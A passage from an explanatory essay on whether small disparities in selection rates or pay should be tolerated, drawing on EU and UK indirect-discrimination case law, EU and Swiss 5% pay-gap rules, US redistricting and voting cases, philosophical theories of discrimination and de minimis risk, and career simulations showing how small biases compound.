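Proving a case may become harder in practice. On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports covered employees, not applicants, so they couldn't be used to calculate selection rates, but investigators used them to decide which employers to examine. Without them, the agency is more likely to miss an employer whose disparity is small, and private plaintiffs will have to get the figures from the employer.

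A plaintiff who gets the figures still faces the circuit split. A well-documented one-point gap can start a claim in Boston under *Jones*, but the claim would probably fail in Houston, in the Fifth Circuit, under *Moore* and *Frazier*.

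## Do other laws fix a number below which a difference is tolerated?

Some do, but few of those numbers make a small difference lawful. Most determine who has to investigate or explain a gap. European and British courts, which hear claims much like disparate impact claims, have not named a figure. Equal pay rules in the European Union and Switzerland both use 5%, with different consequences. In American election law, the Supreme Court treats a population difference under 10% between state legislative districts as minor, yet it has struck down a difference of 0.7% between congressional districts.

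### "Considerably smaller" in Europe and Britain

The European counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

The fullest argument about the size of a disparity concerned a 1985 British rule that let employees claim compensation for unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez lost their jobs in 1991 after about fifteen months. They argued that the rule disadvantaged women because a smaller share of women than men had been in their jobs for two years. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition.

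In the European Court of Justice's *Regina v Secretary of State for Employment, ex parte Nicole Seymour-Smith* (1999), each party proposed a different test. The two women argued that anything more than a minimal difference should need a justification, provided the figures were reliable and covered the whole workforce over a long period. The British government wanted a "markedly different" impact. The European Commission proposed statistical significance. In a workforce of 18.7 million, a full count would make even a twentieth of a percentage point significant, so the Commission's test would have come close to the women's. (The actual figures came from surveys, which have a wider margin of error.)

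The Court adopted none of the three. It asked whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women could meet the condition, and said the 1985 figures did not appear to show this. It added that a "lesser but persistent and relatively constant disparity over a long period" might also be enough, and left the British courts to decide.

The gap was 8.5 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio was 0.89, so the rule would have passed the American four-fifths test. Women were 1.4 times as likely as men to fall short of two years. The Court said judges should look at both the proportions who met the condition and the proportions who didn't, but then discussed only those who met it.

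The case went back to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000) reports a gap of between 7.8 and 8.8 points from 1985 to 1990, falling to 7.1 in 1991 and 4.3 in 1993. Three of the five judges found the gap considerable. Lord Nicholls placed the figures in "borderline country", but he could not dismiss a gap of that size when it had persisted across the whole labour force for seven years. Lord Slynn, in the minority, thought it would be odd to find no discrimination in 1985 and then find it in 1991, when the gap was smaller.

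Lord Slynn's objection is sound if persistence only shows that a gap is real, since figures for a national workforce left little doubt about that in 1985. Persistence matters more if judges care how many people a rule has shut out, because a gap that lasts for years keeps adding to the number of women who lose their jobs without a remedy, even if it never widens. The Court of Appeal had calculated that in 1985 about 370,000 fewer women qualified than would have if men and women had qualified at the same rate.

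The women still lost, because even the judges who found the gap considerable accepted the government's justification that a longer qualifying period would make employers more willing to hire. The evidence for this was thin, and by 1991 nothing showed that the rule had increased employment. Lord Nicholls thought the minister's belief had been reasonable and that six years was not too long to wait for results. He also said that a government must monitor such a rule, and do so more diligently when the disparity is greater.

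#### CHEZ and the meaning of "particular disadvantage"

By then European legislators were changing the wording. The test in the Race Directive of 2000 is whether a practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", and it does not mention proportions. A Bulgarian court later asked whether this phrase covered only serious, obvious and particularly significant cases.

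In the case, *CHEZ* (2015), an electricity supplier mounted meters on pylons six or seven metres above the ground in districts where most residents were Roma. Customers could hardly read them at that height. Elsewhere the supplier placed meters below two metres. It said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court of Justice held that the law requires "no particular degree of seriousness" (judgment republished by the Open Society Justice Initiative, 2018). It read "particular disadvantage" to mean only that the disadvantage falls particularly on people of one ethnic origin.

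The Court clearly removed any minimum for how badly a practice must harm each person, but it was much less clear about how unequally the harm must fall on the two groups. It did not hold that any difference in rates is enough. It repeated an older formula under which a measure must disadvantage "far more persons" with the protected characteristic than without it, and it described the meters as affecting Roma people in "considerably greater proportions". It had no need to decide how large the difference must be, because the supplier had used the high meters only in mainly Roma districts.

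The harm to each person matters again when the defendant offers a justification. Under *CJEU Case C-83/14 / Judgment* (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 2015), the supplier would lose if it had a less restrictive way to prevent tampering or, even without one, if the meters harmed residents excessively in relation to its aims.

#### Essop and the British statute

British law changed its wording in the same way. Under the Sex Discrimination Act 1975, a claimant had to show that the proportion of women who could comply with a condition was "considerably smaller" than the proportion of men. Parliament adopted "particular disadvantage" for many claims in 2003 and for all of them in the Equality Act 2010.

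The UK Supreme Court considered this history in a case about a test that Home Office staff had to pass before seeking promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger candidates. Nobody knew why the rates differed, and the Home Office argued that the claimants had to explain the difference before it had to justify the test.

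Lady Hale, writing for a unanimous court in *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency* (2017, reported in Employment Cases Update), rejected that argument. She thought it "inconceivable" that the later definitions were meant to restrict the earlier ones. She said the claimants had to show that a smaller proportion of their group could pass, and she left out the word "considerably". That suggests a low threshold, but the adverse impact ratio was 0.4, so the court did not have to say how low.

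A second appeal in the same judgment involved a smaller gap. Muslim prison chaplains earned £31,847 on average, 5.8% less than the Christian chaplains' average of £33,811. The gap arose because pay rose with length of service and the Prison Service had not given Muslim chaplains salaried posts before 2002. The court held that the pay scale put Muslim chaplains at a particular disadvantage, without asking whether a 5.8% gap was large enough. The claim still failed because an employment tribunal had found the scale justified during the service's move to a shorter one.

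Lady Hale also explained why a low threshold need not be harsh on employers. She wrote that there is "no shame" in having to justify a practice, and that the smaller the group's disadvantage, the easier the practice is likely to be to justify. The UK's highest court has thus endorsed the sliding scale that some American lawyers find in the 1978 guidelines.

#### Why the judges set no number

European law sets no fixed percentage partly because the Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves national judges to apply it to the facts. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court told them to check whether the statistics covered enough people and whether they reflected a passing or accidental pattern, and a fixed percentage would have left out both checks.

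The newer definition also applies when no percentages are available. It covers a practice that "would" put a group at a disadvantage, so a claimant can challenge a rule before there are any results to measure. In *CHEZ* the Court relied on where the supplier had put the meters and who lived there. In such a case, a numerical minimum would either be no help or force the claimant to collect statistics to prove something obvious.

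The strongest reason is the one Tobia gives in the American debate, that justification already does much of the work of a threshold.

Leaving the question open causes delay and uncertainty, as *Seymour-Smith* shows. The first British court found the gap too small, the Court of Appeal found it large enough, the Court of Justice suggested that the 1985 gap was too small, and the House of Lords split three to two. Nine years passed between the dismissals and the final judgment. An employer reading these decisions still can't tell whether a gap of five percentage points would need a justification.

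### The 5% figures in equal pay

Legislators have been more willing than judges to choose a number. The EU Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 requires employers with at least 100 workers to report pay gaps between women and men separately for each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value.

Under Article 10 of the directive, in the text from the Council of the EU, an employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with the workers' representatives if it meets all of these conditions:

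- Its report shows a difference in average pay of at least 5% between women and men in any category.
- It has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria.
- It has not remedied the unjustified difference within six months of submitting the report.

The assessment is meant to find the causes of the gap and set out measures to remove it. Suppose men in one category earn €40,000 on average. If women in that category average €38,200, the gap is 4.5% and the employer doesn't have to carry out an assessment. If they average €37,800, the gap is 5.5% and the employer must explain it, fix it or begin an assessment.

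An unjustified gap of 4.5% is still not acceptable. Workers can ask the employer to explain any difference, and Article 9 requires the employer to remedy, within a reasonable time, any difference it can't justify, with no minimum size. The 5% figure determines only when the employer must bring in the workers' representatives for a formal assessment.

Article 10 doesn't require statistical significance either, so a small category can easily reach the threshold. If five women and four men each earn €40,000 and a fifth man earns €52,000, the gap is 5.7%. The employer may have a good explanation for that man's pay, and the second condition lets the employer give it. The way an employer draws the categories also affects the result, since a gap in one small group can disappear when the employer merges that group into a larger one. The directive therefore requires employers to group workers in a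 "non-arbitrary manner" using objective criteria.

The directive also shifts the burden of proof when an employer has not met its transparency duties. The employer must then prove in court that it did not discriminate, whatever the size of the pay gap, unless its breach was "manifestly unintentional and of a minor character". This exception is a kind of de minimis rule, but it applies to small reporting failures, not small differences in pay.

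Most EU countries have yet to apply these rules. Only Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta put the directive into national law by the deadline of 7 June 2026, according to *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026), a tracker from the pay-equity software company Trusaic. Greece followed in July, and its provisions on joint assessments took effect on 1 November. Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) reported in September that the other 22 countries had not fully adopted the directive.

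Some of these countries still plan to adopt the directive, Finland in January 2027 and Denmark in March, according to Trusaic. Sweden has suspended its work and wants to renegotiate the directive, and an Estonian minister has said that the country would rather pay a fine than add to the burden on business. The European Commission said in May that it would not "stop the clock", according to the law firm King & Spalding. In July it repeated its commitment to enforcement, according to Davies (2026) in *Gender Pay Transparency Directive*. Even in countries that adopted the directive on time, employers with 150 or more workers don't have to file their first reports until June 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how they will behave near the 5% threshold.

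#### Switzerland's Logib test

Switzerland has used a 5% tolerance for much longer. The federal government offers employers a free pay-analysis tool called Logib and uses it to check firms that win public contracts. Since 2020, Swiss employers with at least 100 employees have also had to analyse their pay, with Logib or another recognised method.

Logib's main method is a regression, which estimates how pay varies with several factors at once. In simplified form:

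log(pay) = constant + effects of education, experience, years of service, skill level and rank + *g* × woman

The last variable is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so *g* is roughly the percentage difference in pay between women and men who are alike on the other factors. A *g* of −0.07 means that a firm's women earn about 7% less than comparable men. The European measure instead compares plain averages within each category of work.

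In the checks on public contracts, a firm fails only if its unexplained gap is statistically significantly greater than 5%. Suppose two firms each have an estimated gap of 7%, which is 2 points above the tolerance. The smaller firm's estimate has a standard error of 2 points, so it is only one standard error above the tolerance and the firm passes. The larger firm fails because its standard error is 0.5 points, which puts its estimate four standard errors above.

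The rationale for the 5% tolerance is that the regression omits some lawful reasons for paying people differently, such as scarce skills or unpleasant working conditions, and estimates a person's experience from age and education instead of measuring it. Some of the unexplained gap may therefore have an innocent cause. On this view, the tolerance allows for errors in the model and doesn't permit a firm to pay women 5% less.

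Swiss trade unions object that it has much the same effect. The Swiss constitution guarantees equal pay for work of equal value and contains no margin. A 5% gap costs a woman more than half a month's pay each year.

The rationale also assumes that the missing information would usually help the employer, when it could just as easily hurt. If the women at a firm have scarcer skills than the men, the regression will understate the gap. The regression also adjusts for rank, so if a firm pays women less because it unfairly keeps them out of senior posts, that part of the difference counts as explained.

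The significance test adds a further allowance on top of the 5% to protect firms from failing by chance, so a small firm can pass with an estimated gap well above the tolerance. A better-designed test might keep the two allowances separate and set the one for missing information by studying how much the missing factors change the results. A woman at a firm that passes can still sue over her own pay.

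### Electoral districts and the band that becomes a target

For more than fifty years, American courts have compared setting a numerical tolerance with refusing to set one, in cases about the population of electoral districts. If one district has more people than another and each elects one representative, a vote in the larger district counts for less. In 1964 the Supreme Court required districts of roughly equal population for both the federal House of Representatives and state legislatures. It relied on a different part of the Constitution for each, and the two lines of cases soon diverged.

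Lawyers usually measure inequality in district populations by the maximum deviation, which is the percentage by which the largest district exceeds the average plus the percentage by which the smallest falls short. If the average district has 100,000 people, the largest 104,000 and the smallest 97,000, the maximum deviation is 7%.

In *Kirkpatrick v. Preisler* (1969), Missouri argued that the population differences between its congressional districts, with a maximum deviation of about 6%, were de minimis and needed no justification. The Court rejected this argument. It had previously required districts to be equal "as nearly as is practicable", and Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, thought a fixed tolerance would contradict that standard. He saw no way to choose a cut-off that wasn't arbitrary, and he thought a tolerance "would encourage legislators to strive for that range" instead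 of equality.

This argument holds even if a 6% difference does little harm. If the law allows no tolerance, a legislature has to start from equality and justify each departure. Once it knows that 6% is safe, it can start from 6% instead and deliberately create differences that might otherwise have arisen by accident, for whatever purpose it likes, including protecting its own members.

Justice Harlan replied in dissent that legislators can gerrymander, or draw districts to favour a party or group, even when the districts have exactly equal populations. His point has held up well, since legislators now routinely draw heavily partisan maps whose districts differ by only a few people. But it shows only that equal population can't prevent every abuse. Justice White would have accepted population differences of 10% to 15% as a rule of thumb, which would still give legislators one more way to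 gain an advantage.

The Court applied *Kirkpatrick* strictly in *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983). New Jersey's largest and smallest congressional districts differed by 3,674 people, or 0.7% of the average. The state pointed out that the census was less accurate than that. The Court struck down the map by five votes to four because the challengers had shown that the legislature could have done better and the state had not justified the difference. One of the rejected plans had a deviation of 0.45%. In the terms used for comparing models, the minimum improvement was close to zero, and an alternative that reduced the deviation by a quarter of a percentage point met it.

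On the same day, in *Brown v. Thomson* (1983), the Court said that it generally treats maximum deviations under 10% as minor in state legislatures. A larger deviation creates a prima facie case, which the state must answer with a justification. Wyoming's map had a deviation of 89%, mainly because the state gave even its smallest county a seat. The Court upheld that seat because Wyoming had a long and consistent policy of respecting county boundaries. States have more freedom with their own legislative districts partly because they often want those districts to follow town and county lines.

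Georgia's legislators used the 10% band as Brennan had predicted. After the 2000 census they drew maps for both chambers with maximum deviations of 9.98%. They believed that anything under 10% was safe, and they used that leeway to favour rural south Georgia and inner-city Atlanta and to protect Democratic incumbents. A federal court struck down the maps in *Larios v. Cox* (2004), and the Supreme Court affirmed. One state doesn't show how often this happens, but a figure of 9.98% in both chambers is hard to explain unless the legislators were aiming just below 10%.

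The Supreme Court clarified the rule in *Harris v. Arizona Independent Redistricting Commission* (2016), where the deviation was 8.8%. Challengers can attack a map below 10%, but they must prove that illegitimate aims probably explain the deviation. The Court expected such challenges to succeed only rarely, and this one failed.

The Court has also become more willing to accept states' reasons for population deviations in congressional maps. In *Tennant v. Jefferson County Commission* (2012), it upheld a West Virginia map with a deviation of 0.79%, slightly more than New Jersey's. West Virginia wanted to keep counties whole, avoid contests between incumbents and move few people to new districts, and no alternative with a smaller deviation met all three aims. *Tennant* didn't create a tolerance, since the state still had to justify the deviation.

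A lower court had thought that a 0.79% population difference between districts was no longer minor because modern software made it easy to draw more equal ones. The Supreme Court disagreed, because better software doesn't make a difference of that size dilute anyone's vote more than it did in 1983. The harm a difference causes is separate from how easily someone could remove it, and the two can support different rules. A firm that can easily find a fairer model has a weaker excuse for keeping the old one, even though the old model's disparity is no worse than before.

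Population is unusually easy to equalise, because a mapmaker can move a boundary by one street and bring two districts within a few people of each other. An employer has no comparable way to equalise selection rates, and Title VII forbids some of the most direct methods, such as adjusting scores by race. A standard with no tolerance, like the one for congressional districts, would therefore be much harder to meet in employment. Brennan's point about incentives applies more easily, since a software vendor who retrains a model until it reaches an adverse impact ratio of 0.8 is also aiming for the tolerated range rather than for equality.

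### One percent or twice as many

In voting rights cases, the argument has been about how to measure a small disparity. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits voting rules that result in a denial or abridgement of the right to vote on account of race. In *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), the Supreme Court considered an Arizona rule under which officials discarded the whole ballot of anyone who voted in the wrong precinct, including votes for offices the voter was entitled to vote on. Among in-person voters on election day in 2016, a little over 1% of Hispanic, Black and Native American voters voted in the wrong precinct, compared with about 0.5% of other voters.

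Justice Alito, writing for six justices, called this disparity small in absolute terms. He reasoned that a rule that works for at least 98% of voters in every group is unlikely to make an election unequally open. He also warned that ratios can exaggerate small differences. If 99.9% of white voters and 99.7% of Black voters have photo identification, Black voters are three times as likely to lack it, but he considered that comparison misleading because the two groups have identification at nearly the same rate.

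Justice Kagan, in dissent, stressed that minority voters were about twice as likely to have their ballots discarded. She also questioned whether the number of discarded ballots was too small to matter in an election. The winning margin in Arizona's 2020 presidential election was 10,457 votes, fewer than the state had discarded under this rule in two of the three previous presidential elections.

Both descriptions are correct. The ratio of successful ballots is about 0.995, while the ratio of discarded ones is about 2. The Boston drug-testing case had the same pattern because nearly everyone passed. Alito's description is useful for judging how open the system is to a typical voter, and Kagan's for judging who is harmed when the system fails. Her point about close elections also shows that a small percentage can be many votes.

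The majority did not set a numerical minimum. It weighed the size of the disparity alongside other factors, including how much the rule burdens voters, what other ways of voting the state offers and how strong the state's reasons are. It also declined to apply Title VII's approach, so a state doesn't have to show that its rule is necessary or that no less discriminatory alternative would serve its aims. A small disparity therefore weakens a plaintiff's case more in voting than in employment, because once a disparity is shown, a state has less to prove than an employer does.

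The Court narrowed Section 2 further in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). It struck down a Louisiana congressional map with a second majority-Black district and tied liability for district maps closely to evidence of intentional discrimination. *Callais* did not overrule *Brnovich*, which remains the main precedent on voting procedures. But if lower courts extend the emphasis on intent to those procedures, a disparity will count mainly as evidence of what legislators intended, and a difference between 1% and 0.5% is weak evidence of that, however a judge measures it.

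### Safe harbours, triggers and burdens of proof

The same percentage can serve as a safe harbour, a trigger for inquiry or a burden-shifting threshold, depending on the law. Under a safe harbour, anyone who stays within the limit is protected from liability. A trigger for inquiry requires someone to investigate gaps above the limit, but smaller gaps can still be challenged. Under a burden-shifting threshold, the defendant has to justify a difference that exceeds the limit, while the challenger has to show that something is wrong with a smaller one.

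| Rule | Limit | Within the limit | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, US employment | Ratio of 0.8 | Agencies generally take no action, but workers can sue | Agencies generally infer adverse impact |
| EU joint pay assessment | 5% | Employer must still remedy an unjustified gap | Joint assessment, unless the employer justifies or fixes the gap |
| Swiss checks on public contracts | Significantly above 5% | Firm passes, but workers can sue | Firm fails and can face sanctions |
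| US state legislative districts | 10% | Challenger must prove an illegitimate aim | State must justify the deviation |
| US congressional districts | None | Not applicable | State must justify any avoidable difference |

None of these rules is a complete safe harbour. The Swiss test comes closest, because a firm that passes it meets the government's requirement for contractors, though its employees may still have a claim. The four-fifths rule and the European 5% threshold trigger further scrutiny, and the 10% rule for state legislatures shifts the burden of proof.

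Suppose an employer finds that it pays women 4.9% less than men in the same category and has no good explanation. With a 5% safe harbour, it could legally leave the gap in place, and its lawyers might advise it not to spend money on closing it. Under the European trigger, it avoids a joint assessment but still owes the women equal pay. If 5% only shifted the burden of proof, the women could sue, but they would need evidence beyond the gap itself, most of which the employer might hold.

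Brennan's objection is therefore strongest against a safe harbour, where staying just inside the limit gives complete protection. It has less force against a trigger, because an employer at 4.9% remains exposed. But people don't always notice which kind of limit applies. Georgia's legislators lost in court after they treated a burden-shifting threshold as a safe harbour and drew maps with a 9.98% population deviation.

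## Is it ethically acceptable to ignore a small disparity?

Even when a small disparity is legal, an employer may wonder whether it ought to close the gap. If doing so has no downside, it almost certainly should. For example, a firm with two equally good models should use the one with the smaller disparity, even if the difference is a tenth of a point. The obligation is more debatable when closing the gap would require, say, a month of an analyst's time or make the model slightly less accurate.

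The simplest reason to ignore a small disparity is that it has little effect on any one person. If 50% of men and 49% of women pass a screening test, a woman's chance of passing is one percentage point lower than a man's, and applying in a busy week may well reduce her chance by more.

Limited time and money also justify postponing work on a small disparity, but not ignoring it indefinitely. A compliance team that can investigate only one test this year should choose the one that women pass at half the men's rate over the one with an adverse impact ratio of 0.98. Once the team has dealt with the worse test, the smaller gap becomes a higher priority. If someone finds a free way to remove it sooner, limited resources are no longer a reason to wait.

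Noise in the data can also justify doing nothing. A firm that adjusts its model in response to a one-point gap among a few hundred applicants may be reacting to chance, and may even create a disparity where there wasn't one. A small employer can reasonably wait for more data, but a vendor with a million records already has enough to tell whether a gap that size is due to chance.

The main argument for ignoring a small disparity that is certainly real is that it does little harm. The strength of that argument depends on why discrimination is wrong, and philosophers disagree about that.

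### Harm, demeaning treatment and disrespect

In *Born Free and Equal?* (2013), Lippert-Rasmussen argues that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. Harm comes in degrees, so on this view a small gap is usually a small wrong, which an employer can weigh against the cost of fixing it, but there is no threshold below which a gap stops being wrong. Lippert-Rasmussen also gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off, so a one-point gap in hiring for minimum-wage work could matter more than a three-point gap among candidates for partnership at a law firm.

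This view is harder to defend when the number of jobs is fixed. Every job a woman loses because of a skewed test goes to a man, so his gain may roughly cancel her loss. Giving extra weight to the interests of the badly off can explain why the result is still bad, but only if the women who lose out are worse off than the men who benefit.

Hellman, in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), asks instead whether the treatment demeans people by putting them down as having less moral worth. The answer depends on what the treatment means in its social setting, and neither good intentions nor a small loss can excuse treatment that demeans. A rule that sent Black passengers to the back of a bus was a grave wrong, even though the extra walk was short. A one-point gap that nobody could see without analysing 100,000 records is unlikely to demean anyone, but a ten-point gap with the same hidden origin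 might not either, so Hellman's theory gives little help in setting a threshold.

In later work on indirect discrimination, Hellman adds a duty to avoid compounding earlier injustice. Suppose women score slightly lower on a test because their schools steered them away from the subject. An employer that relies on the test compounds that injustice. A small gap caused by injustice could deserve more attention than a larger gap without such a cause.

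In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Eidelson argues that the wrong lies in how someone decides. People act disrespectfully when they fail to give another person's interests or autonomy the weight they deserve. The size of a disparity therefore doesn't show how much disrespect, if any, led to it.

In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), Moreau argues that discrimination can be wrong in several ways. It can keep a group in a subordinate position. It can take away what Moreau calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to make choices without always having to consider how others will react to one's race or sex. It can also deny people a basic good that they need to live as equals in their society. Moreau applies all three to indirect discrimination too.

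The size of a disparity matters differently for each of Moreau's wrongs. A one-point gap hardly limits deliberative freedom, because a woman deciding whether to apply doesn't need to plan around it. But it can help keep women subordinate if it is one of many gaps that disadvantage them. Someone who can't get housing lacks a basic good entirely, whether the gap between groups is one point or thirty.

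These theories differ more over intention than over size. Suppose a manager secretly takes a tenth of a point off every woman's score out of 100, and this year the deduction changes nobody's result. Under Eidelson's theory, the manager has clearly acted wrongly. Under a theory based on harm, almost the only objection is the risk that the deduction will matter next year, which seems to me a serious weakness in the theory. American law is close to Eidelson's view, since *Muldrow* requires a worker who was treated worse because of sex to show only "some harm".

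An unintended gap is harder to judge once the firm has measured it, because the firm then knowingly keeps a model that produces a gap it doesn't want. Eidelson's theory suggests asking how the firm would have reacted if the same gap had gone against men. If it fixes one-point gaps that hurt men but ignores one-point gaps that hurt women, size can't be its real reason for doing nothing.

### A small chance or a lost job

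In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that tiny effects can matter. He imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn raises the current enough for the victim to notice, but by the end the victim is in agony. Then the torturers change their routine, and each presses a button that turns the switch once for every one of the thousand victims. The victims end up in the same agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

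Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself. In his example, many torturers each press a button that adds imperceptibly to their victims' pain, and together they cause severe pain. An employer with a one-point gap is in a similar position if many other employers have one too, although a hiring test, unlike the button, has a legitimate use. The employer can't excuse its gap just because its own contribution is small, but it doesn't follow that every employer must remove its contribution whatever that requires.

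The torturers' victims each suffer a tiny amount from each button. Selection doesn't work like that, because no woman receives a hundredth of a rejection. If 100,000 women take a test and 49% pass instead of 50%, about 1,000 fewer women pass, and each of them loses the whole opportunity. The gap leaves everyone else's result as it was. (The figure of 1,000 assumes that the firm could pass more people. If the number of places is fixed and 100,000 men also applied, equal rates would be 49.5%, and about 500 places would change hands.)

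Nobody can identify the thousand women, because most of the women who failed would have failed anyway and the records don't distinguish the two groups. This makes the harm easy to overlook and hard to sue over, but it doesn't make it smaller. Public health officials face the same problem when a pollutant causes a few extra cancer deaths in a large city, and they count those deaths even though they can't tell which people the pollutant killed.

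When each of 100,000 women has a one-point lower chance of a job, women get about a thousand fewer jobs in total. A defender of small gaps could reply that fairness concerns people's chances before the test, and that each woman lost only one point. That individual loss is small, since most people would accept it in exchange for a modest benefit. But a chance of a job matters because of the job, so dividing the loss among 100,000 women doesn't make the total any smaller.

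Some disparities slightly harm everyone in the disadvantaged group. Suppose a lender charges one group 0.01 percentage points more interest, which comes to about $30 in the first year on a $300,000 mortgage. For each borrower, the claim that this harm is trivial is much more convincing than it is for a gap in approval rates, where the people affected get no loan. However, 100,000 such mortgages would bring the lender an extra $3 million that year.

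### The dispute over very small risks

Before anyone takes the test, a one-point gap is a small added risk of rejection for every woman. Philosophers and risk analysts have argued for decades about whether people may ignore risks below some size, which they call de minimis risks. *What Is a De Minimis Risk?* (Peterson, 2002) traces the term to the legal maxim.

Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, defines a government procedure as having a de minimis criterion if officials must check whether the probability of an outcome falls below a low threshold and the answer affects what they choose. Adler argues that fully rational officials would not need such a threshold, because they could give a small risk a small weight. Real officials have limited time and information, so some thresholds are probably justified, though Adler doubts that anyone knows which.

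In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Stefánsson and Lundgren go further and argue that these thresholds have no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. They base this on a dilemma about whether to apply the threshold to each risk separately or to all risks together.

Applying a threshold to each risk separately can lead to absurd results. Suppose the threshold is one in 1,000, and a person is certain to die in one of 2,000 equally likely ways. The probability of each is below the threshold, so a decision maker who checks them one at a time would ignore a certain death. Adding up the risks before comparing the total with the threshold avoids this problem, but ordinary people rarely know enough to do that, and anyone who did know enough could weigh the risks directly.

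Small disparities raise the same dilemma because they can add up, and I think this is the best argument against a general permission to ignore them. An employer that checks each hiring step separately may find only trivial gaps. But the total that matters to an applicant includes the gaps at school, at university and at every hiring step at every employer, and no employer can calculate it.

Stefánsson and Lundgren also imagine an analyst ranking playground paints by health risk. If two paints are alike except that one is worse in some very unlikely case, an analyst who ignores that case must rank them equally, even though one is clearly better. A firm choosing between two equally accurate models with slightly different disparities would make the same mistake if it ignored the difference.

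Aven and Seif defend the de minimis principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied to them in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to rescue the principle by replacing probability with abnormality as the test. On this approach, a person may ignore a possibility if it is abnormal enough, which roughly means that it would need a special explanation if it happened. The collapse of a sound bridge on a calm day would need such an explanation, but a lottery win would not, even if it was very unlikely. Stefánsson and Lundgren have objected to this version too, and Smith suggests possible modifications in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*.

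Even if Smith is right, the approach gives a firm little reason to ignore a disparity it has measured. If a model has passed women at a slightly lower rate than men for years, the firm should expect the same next month, and the resulting losses would need no special explanation.

Adler's practical point still holds. People with limited time can't investigate everything, and a rule of thumb for setting small gaps aside may do more good than trying to address them all. But only its results can justify such a rule, so it matters a great deal whether the gaps it sets aside stay small.

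### Eleven stages in a row

Suppose a career has 11 stages, and at each one women pass at 98% of the men's rate. If the stages are independent, the overall ratio is 0.98^11, or about 0.80. No single stage would worry an enforcement agency, but together they bring the ratio almost exactly to the four-fifths threshold, and a twelfth stage would lower it to 0.785.

How many people this affects depends on how hard the stages are:

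| Pass rate at each stage (men, women) | Pass all 11 (men, women) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 96.04% | 80.1%, 64.1% | 16 points |
| 90%, 88.2% | 31.4%, 25.1% | 6.3 points |
| 50%, 49% | 0.049%, 0.039% | 0.01 points |

The ratio is 0.80 in every row. In the first row, a gap of two points at each stage leaves women 16 points behind. In the last row, hardly anyone reaches the end, so the gap in percentage points is close to zero, but the few who do are disproportionately men.

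The example depends on the stages being independent. If all 11 stages used the same test and each person always got the same score, anyone who passed the first stage would pass the rest, and the overall ratio would stay at 0.98. Stages can also offset each other. Women who pass a stage that is slightly harder on women may be slightly stronger on average than the men who pass it, in which case a fair later stage would favour them.

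Small gaps compound only if each stage disadvantages the women who passed the earlier ones. This can happen when different evaluators share the same bias, but it is much less likely when a single early obstacle explains all the gaps.

An employer that runs all 11 stages can calculate their combined disparity. But if the stages are split among a school, a university, an internship programme and several employers, each will see a ratio of 0.98 and may reasonably think it has nothing to fix.

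### Simulated careers

Researchers can't easily follow thousands of people through whole careers while holding everything but bias constant, so they have simulated companies. Martell, Lane and Emrich published the best-known simulation, *Male-Female Differences*, in 1996. Their company started with equal numbers of men and women at each of its eight levels, with 500 people at the bottom level and 10 at the top.

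Each simulated employee had a performance score, and men had a small bonus added to theirs. In each round, 15% of the staff left at random, the highest scorers at each level moved up to fill the vacancies, and new people joined at the bottom. The simulation ran until none of the original staff remained. When gender explained 1% of the variation in scores, men ended up with 65% of the top jobs. When it explained 5%, they ended up with 71%.

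The 1% sounds negligible, and people often misdescribe it. *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women faculty of colour, gives the 65% result as the effect of "a 1% downgrade" in women's performance evaluations. But a share of variance is a different measure from a percentage cut in a score. If *r*² is the share of variance that gender explains and the groups are equal in size, the standardised mean difference is

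*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

With *r*² = 0.01, *r* is 0.1 and *d* is about 0.2, so men's average score is about a fifth of a standard deviation higher than women's. If a company promotes the top 10% of its men, the same cut-off promotes about 6.9% of its women. The adverse impact ratio is then 0.69, which would fail the four-fifths rule in the first round of promotions.

In the simulation, the bias explains a small share of variance, but the gap in promotion rates is substantial from the start, because promotion is competitive and a slight shift in average scores matters most near the top. The simulation is therefore strong evidence against judging a bias by the share of variance it explains, but weaker evidence that a ratio of 0.98 will grow into a serious disparity.

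The same caution applies to *Bias in Context* (Hardy et al., 2022). The paper combined recent experiments in which people rated job candidates who differed in gender and qualifications. Bias against women averaged 0.30 standard deviations, compared with 1.61 for the effect of better qualifications. In hiring simulations using these values, the bias produced meaningful discrimination and lost productivity, even when employers used very accurate assessments or recruited more women.

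Hardy and colleagues call the bias small, and it is small compared with the effect of qualifications. But in the first section's pass-mark table, a bias of the same size, 0.3 standard deviations, produced a 12-point gap at the middling pass mark, which most people would not consider trivial.

#### How a tiny bias accumulates

*Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021; revised version published in a sociology journal in 2022) is a better test of whether small disparities grow. It keeps the eight-level company but gives employees projects that succeed or fail at random with equal probability. Success raises an employee's standing by about 10 points, and failure lowers it by about 10. Every 24 projects, the company promotes the employees with the highest standing.

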